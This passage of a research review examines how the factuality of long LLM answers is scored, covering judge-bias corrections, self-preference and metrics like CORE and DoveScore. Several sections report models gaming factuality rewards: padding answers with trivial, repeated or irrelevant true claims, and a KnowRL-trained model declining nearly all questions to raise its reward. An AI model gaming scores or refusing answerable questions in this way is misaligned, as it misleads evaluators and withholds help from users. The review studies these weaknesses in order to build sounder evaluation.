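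For single yes-or-no verdicts, this gives the formula with a and b again. The "impute-then-average" method in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces each verdict with the chance that a person would mark the claim positive, which is a for an accepted claim and b for a rejected one. The average is therefore qa + (1 − q)b. The paper proves that in large samples this is as precise as PPI++ with the best λ, and that no standard method does better without further assumptions.

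In practice, the most important conditions for correcting scores are that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored and that the verifier was not tuned on the labels used to correct it. The first rules out labelling only the rejected claims, as the WildHallucinations audit did. The second means that a team that adjusts a verifier's prompt until it matches 100 human labels needs new labels to measure its errors, because the verifier will look more accurate on the old labels than it is.

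### Tests with language models as judges

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 comparisons, all labelled by humans, but the correction used only a random 10% of those labels. They repeated this 1,000 times and counted how often a 90% interval contained the real win rate. For several combinations of judge and models, the interval from the raw verdicts never contained it. The PPI++ interval contained it close to 90% of the time.

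But the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, too wide to tell which model people preferred. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals roughly 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful. Both judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity totalling between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

*The RAT* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that a system answers from retrieved documents. GPT-4o-mini accepted too many bad answers, and its many labels could not replace even a modest number of human ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human labels a study needs for a given precision. None of these tests used long answers split into claims, but the same lesson should apply there, that a correction removes a verifier's bias, while the number of human labels saved depends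 on how well the verifier's scores track human ones.

### Error rates that differ between models

It would be cheaper to measure a verifier's error rates once and reuse them for every model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that could allow this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology. It solves the equation for the measured score:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{q + r - 1}{s + r - 1}$$

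Unlike a and b, sensitivity and specificity do not automatically change when a model makes more errors, but they can differ between models if one model's mistakes are harder to spot. The denominator, Youden's J, is close to zero for a weak judge, so dividing by it magnifies any error in s or r.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when two models share one set of error rates. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known, and a larger model judged their answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy lead, in points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

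| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen when it was actually ahead, and the 95% interval (−49 to −19) excluded the true difference. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval also missed the true value. In maths, the judge was better and its error rates were similar for the two models, but the shared correction still turned a near tie into a clear win for Qwen.

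These results show that a correction can make a comparison worse than the raw scores, but two subjects and two small models are too few to show how common such reversals are. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model, reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. For long-form benchmarks, an audit of one model's claims is therefore not a safe basis for correcting another model's score.

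### Whether judges favour their own family

Judges may also treat models differently because they prefer text like their own. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers to difficult prompts with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did, and some rated them higher. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that every tested judge of image-and-text tasks favoured its own output, although GPT-4o did so only slightly. Judges based on Qwen models also favoured a related model in 9 of 12 pairings.

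A judge model's preference for its own family is hard to separate from quality, because a strong judge may rate its family's answers highly when they are in fact good. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can mix the two. It also cites evidence that judges favour their own family when grading against a rubric, which is closer to checking claims than choosing the better of two answers is.

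In FActScore, ChatGPT checked claims against retrieved passages and overestimated the precision of its own biographies by 6.8 points, but that of PerplexityAI's by only 0.8. Most of this difference can be explained without favouritism. PerplexityAI's biographies contained fewer unsupported claims that ChatGPT could accept by mistake, so a judge with the same error rates for both sets would overestimate PerplexityAI's precision by only about 3 points.

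Fiedler's study also shows little sign that judges give higher scores to models from their own family. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually ahead of Qwen, but the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put it 11.5 points behind. Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind.

A verifier's preference for familiar writing should matter less when it checks short, rewritten claims against evidence than when it grades whole answers, because the claims keep little of the original style. Shared mistakes may be a greater danger. Two models trained on similar text can learn the same falsehood, and a verifier that relies on memory when there is little evidence would accept it. Researchers could test for this by having people label claims from several models, then checking whether the verifier accepts more unsupported claims from its own model family than from others.

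## How a score can rise without better answers

Suppose the answer about the invented Tellin Bridge gained eight more true claims, such as that the Tellin Bridge is a bridge, that it exists and that people built it. The reader would learn nothing new, but the answer's factual precision would rise from 75% to 87.5% (14 of 16). Its F1@20 would rise from 0.43 to 0.78, because that score also depends on the number of supported claims. A more accurate verifier wouldn't prevent this, because the added claims are true.

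### Repeated and trivial claims

The University of Cambridge answer in WildHallucinations contained a few such claims by accident. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can learn to produce such claims. The researchers wrote a handful of sample biographies that either stated the obvious or repeated an easy fact, and had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write more like them. They then trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the results.

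GPT-2's trivial biographies had a FActScore of 82.2%, while Mistral's ordinary biographies had only 54.0%. To keep trivial answers from scoring higher, Jiang and colleagues added a step called CORE between splitting an answer into claims and checking them. It selects distinct and informative claims, and only these count towards the score.

CORE first gives each claim a weight. The user, or a language model, lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X is famous" for biographies. A small model then estimates how likely the claim c is, given each statement h on that list H:

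$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\,\big[-\log p(c \mid h)\big]$$

A claim has a weight of 0 if one of the statements makes it certain, 0.7 if its probability is 50%, and 4.6 if its probability is 1%. CORE then looks for the set of claims that has the highest total weight and contains no claim that implies another. For example, "Adil Rami is a footballer" and "Adil Rami plays football professionally" cannot both count if the second implies the first. CORE also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from.

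| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Repetition did not raise GPT-2's score, probably because a model has to state at least one correct fact about a person before repeating that fact can help.

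In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never on CORE.

These tests show that CORE blocks the two tricks it was designed to block, but the researchers did not compare its scores with human labels, so we don't know if they are closer to the scores a person would give. On medical questions, CORE lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, so it may also discard some useful claims. A claim can also be distinct and informative but irrelevant to the question, so CORE's weights can include a separate relevance judgement.

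### Answering only the easy prompts

A model can also raise its average by declining most prompts, as a model trained with KnowRL did on SimpleQA. KnowRL's reward can encourage this, because it gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 point for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, an attempt scores 3p − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds.

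When Amatya and colleagues trained models this way, four runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of the questions. A fifth run used the learning rate and preparatory training stage specified in the KnowRL paper, and it had almost no refusals. The reward can therefore lead to near-total refusal, but it doesn't always.

### One biography, two people

An answer can also mislead when every claim in it is informative, relevant and true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley that had a FActScore of 100%. It gave his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the first is for a swimmer and the second is for an American football figure of the same name.

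To study such mergers, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people in Wikipedia share, with an average of 4.6 people per name. They gave models five Wikipedia passages about each name and asked for a biography. They also devised a stricter score, D-FActScore, which first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group to one real person and checks the whole group against that person's article. If A_{y,i} is the i-th group of claims in answer y and C_i is the matching article,

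$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_i \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\,C_i \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Real people per biography | People a reader would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.7 | 1.3 |

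Llama ranked above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, but it rarely made clear that the sentences were about different people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate account of each person.

An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order, but its scores were up to 8 points too high. The gaps in the table come from names chosen to cause confusion, so they should be much smaller on typical prompts and smaller still in WildHallucinations, which excludes ambiguous names.

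### True events in a false order

True statements can also give a false account if they are in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, who leaves Mike because he is violent and later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing with John first, the outing seems to have provoked Mike's violence, even though every event happened.

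Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent story in the new order. The easiest of four versions reverses the order of 80% to 90% of event pairs, and the hardest reverses 5% to 15%.

The researchers then tested how well different methods could tell the true summaries from the rearranged ones. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a method gives a true summary a higher score than a rearranged one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

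| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| FActScore, claim by claim | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text at once | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected, since both versions contain the same claims. DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed for this problem, separates events from descriptions such as "octopuses have three hearts". Its formula is

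$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where α is the share of claims that are events, and S_E and S_D are the precision of the events and the descriptions. S_O is the share of pairs of correct events that are in the right order. A story made only of true events, with 60% of the pairs reversed, would score 0.4 instead of 1.

DoveScore, which uses GPT-4o-mini for each of its steps, beat GPT-4o-mini alone by only about one point. On the hardest version it scored 57.9%, slightly below a Qwen model that read the whole text (59.2%). Checking the order of events is a sensible idea, but it did not yet work well with a small model. MontageLie tests the scoring methods on deliberate distortions, so it does not measure how often models rearrange events in ordinary answers.

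Neither D-FActScore nor DoveScore would catch every false connection. Chiang and Lee give the example of the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. The word "because" is the only error, since both parts are true and concern the right subjects, and their order doesn't matter.

### Training a model to score well

These weaknesses matter more when researchers use the score to train a model, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It said that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, which gave the answer high precision and a large number of supported claims.

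The method in that paper, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, therefore includes relevance in the reward. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, the reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers it to the original model's answer}]$$

The first term is close to factual precision. The added 1 avoids division by zero and penalises very short answers. For example, one supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while nine out of nine score 0.9. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards overall quality and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

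The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 sample answers. The model then wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 prompts, and further training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for this training, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

Several versions of the reward were compared on six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

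| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. A benchmark that combined precision with a count of supported claims would have ranked it well above the untrained model, although GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers 63% of the time. The researchers found that the trained model had added general facts that had little to do with the question.

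The main published result uses precision and relevance without the detail term. Precision rose by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%. However, VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final scores, though with different underlying models. The researchers did not have people check the answers, and they acknowledge that training may have adapted the model to VeriScore's quirks.

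### Five methods, reproduced

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FactGRPO and four other training methods, first with each method's own models and tests. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

| Method | Published result | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 51.2% win rate against standard training | 37.7%, though its factuality gain held up |
| FactAlign | F1@100 up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points when retrained; up 2.7 with the released model |
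| KnowRL | SimpleQA score up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7%, but with far more refusals |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision up 21.2 points | Up 1.1 points |
| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran the same tests on the resulting models. The only statistically significant gains over the untrained model were FAITH's in precision and FactGRPO's small one in F1@20. Both were on biographies and appeared only when irrelevant claims earned no credit.

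About two fifths of the long answers from models that wrote full answers contained supported but irrelevant claims. One FactGRPO model answered a question about the garden designer Diego Suarez by writing that it had no information and then explaining what garden designers do. The precision term alone gave this answer a reward of 0.93. Another answer, to a question about Rangi Te Kanawa, was mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. Both examples come from a run that omitted the relevance term by mistake, but a second run that included it scored about the same.

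Amatya and colleagues conclude that models exploit this weakness in the reward. Their data clearly show that irrelevant claims raise the reward, but not that training made such claims more common. The untrained model averaged about 1.4 irrelevant claims per biography, and FactGRPO about 1.1. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions, the untrained model averaged 4.0 and FactGRPO 4.4, so most of the padding was there before training.

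### What a relevance filter changes

The filter is a language model that judges whether each claim answers the prompt. It lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact.

| Model | Biographies, unfiltered | Biographies, filtered | Alpaca-Fact, unfiltered | Alpaca-Fact, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |

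With the filter, FactGRPO moves ahead of the untrained model on biographies and falls behind it on Alpaca-Fact. None of these differences is significant, but they show that filtering can change which model appears better.

These drops are upper limits, because the 300-claim audit found that the filter removes too much, even though the annotators were told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. Relevance is also partly subjective, since a detail about a person's home town may be padding to one reader and useful context to another.

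### How far the reproduction can be trusted

The strongest objection to the reproduction is its small scale. FactGRPO got 400 training steps, 11% of the published number, and Amatya and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They say this run shows what the method does with a tenth of its training budget, not how well the full method works. In the shared comparison, they used only one 8-billion-parameter model and trained it once per method, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. Some components were also missing, including FAITH's retrieval stage and part of FactAlign's training data.

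But less training in the second stage cannot fully explain the gap, because the results already differed after the first. In the original paper, the first stage alone raised FactGRPO's precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. When Amatya and colleagues ran that stage with the same 3,000 released examples, precision went from 35.1% to 35.3%. The two teams used different sets of biography prompts and may have differed in other details of training or scoring, so the reason for this discrepancy is unclear.

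A third team's results fall between those of the two earlier teams. *Only Say What You Know* tested the FactGRPO reward on four models, using VeriScore's F1. The score rose by 6.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, the model both earlier teams used, and by 1.7 for Qwen3-14B, but fell slightly for the two smaller Qwen3 models. The improvement on Llama therefore doesn't carry over reliably to other models.

The paper's own method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to leave the unreliable ones out of the answer. It raised Llama's score by 10.3 points and shortened the Qwen3 models' final answers by 56% to 63%. F1 penalises answers with too few supported claims, so the higher scores suggest that the models mostly cut unsupported material. But the scoring did not filter claims for relevance, so it is unclear whether the remaining claims answered the questions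 better.

### Rewards that are harder to exploit

Newer training methods try to block particular tricks. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, groups claims that say the same thing in different words, so repeating a claim doesn't affect the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a list of facts prepared in advance and penalizes long or redundant answers. But blocking one trick may lead a model to another. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies rewards for staying faithful to source documents and finds that models exploit them by copying, and that common defences just replace one exploit with another.

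Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, deduct a fixed amount for every claim, so that a supported claim earns 0.4 points and an unsupported one loses 0.6. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score only if the claim has a better than 60% chance of being right. If the claims are not relevant or cannot be checked, the whole answer gets −1. The model also learns to state its confidence in each claim, so doubtful ones can be dropped from the final answer.

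Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies, some of the largest gains reported by any 2026 method. FactGRPO reached 79.4% and 47.1% in the same comparison. Relevance was a condition during training, but the accuracy figures measure only whether claims are correct, not how relevant the final answers were.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether answers covered what the question asked for. For each question, two language models each wrote a checklist of required and optional points, and a third merged the two lists. An answer about Leon Wildes would earn nothing for general facts about immigration law. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards.

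| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Support, detail and preference (adapted from FactGRPO) | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |

Training with the reward adapted from FactGRPO led the model to write more factual sentences than the untrained model, but they covered less of what the questions required. Combining the support reward with the checklist improved both support and coverage, although support rose much less than with the support reward alone. The same combination worked better on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 36.4% to 46.1%.

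This is the best evidence so far that training can make long answers both more accurate and more complete. But it depends heavily on language models, because two of the models that helped prepare the checklists also judged the answers. If both are wrong in the same way about what a question requires, a model could learn to score higher without giving more useful answers.
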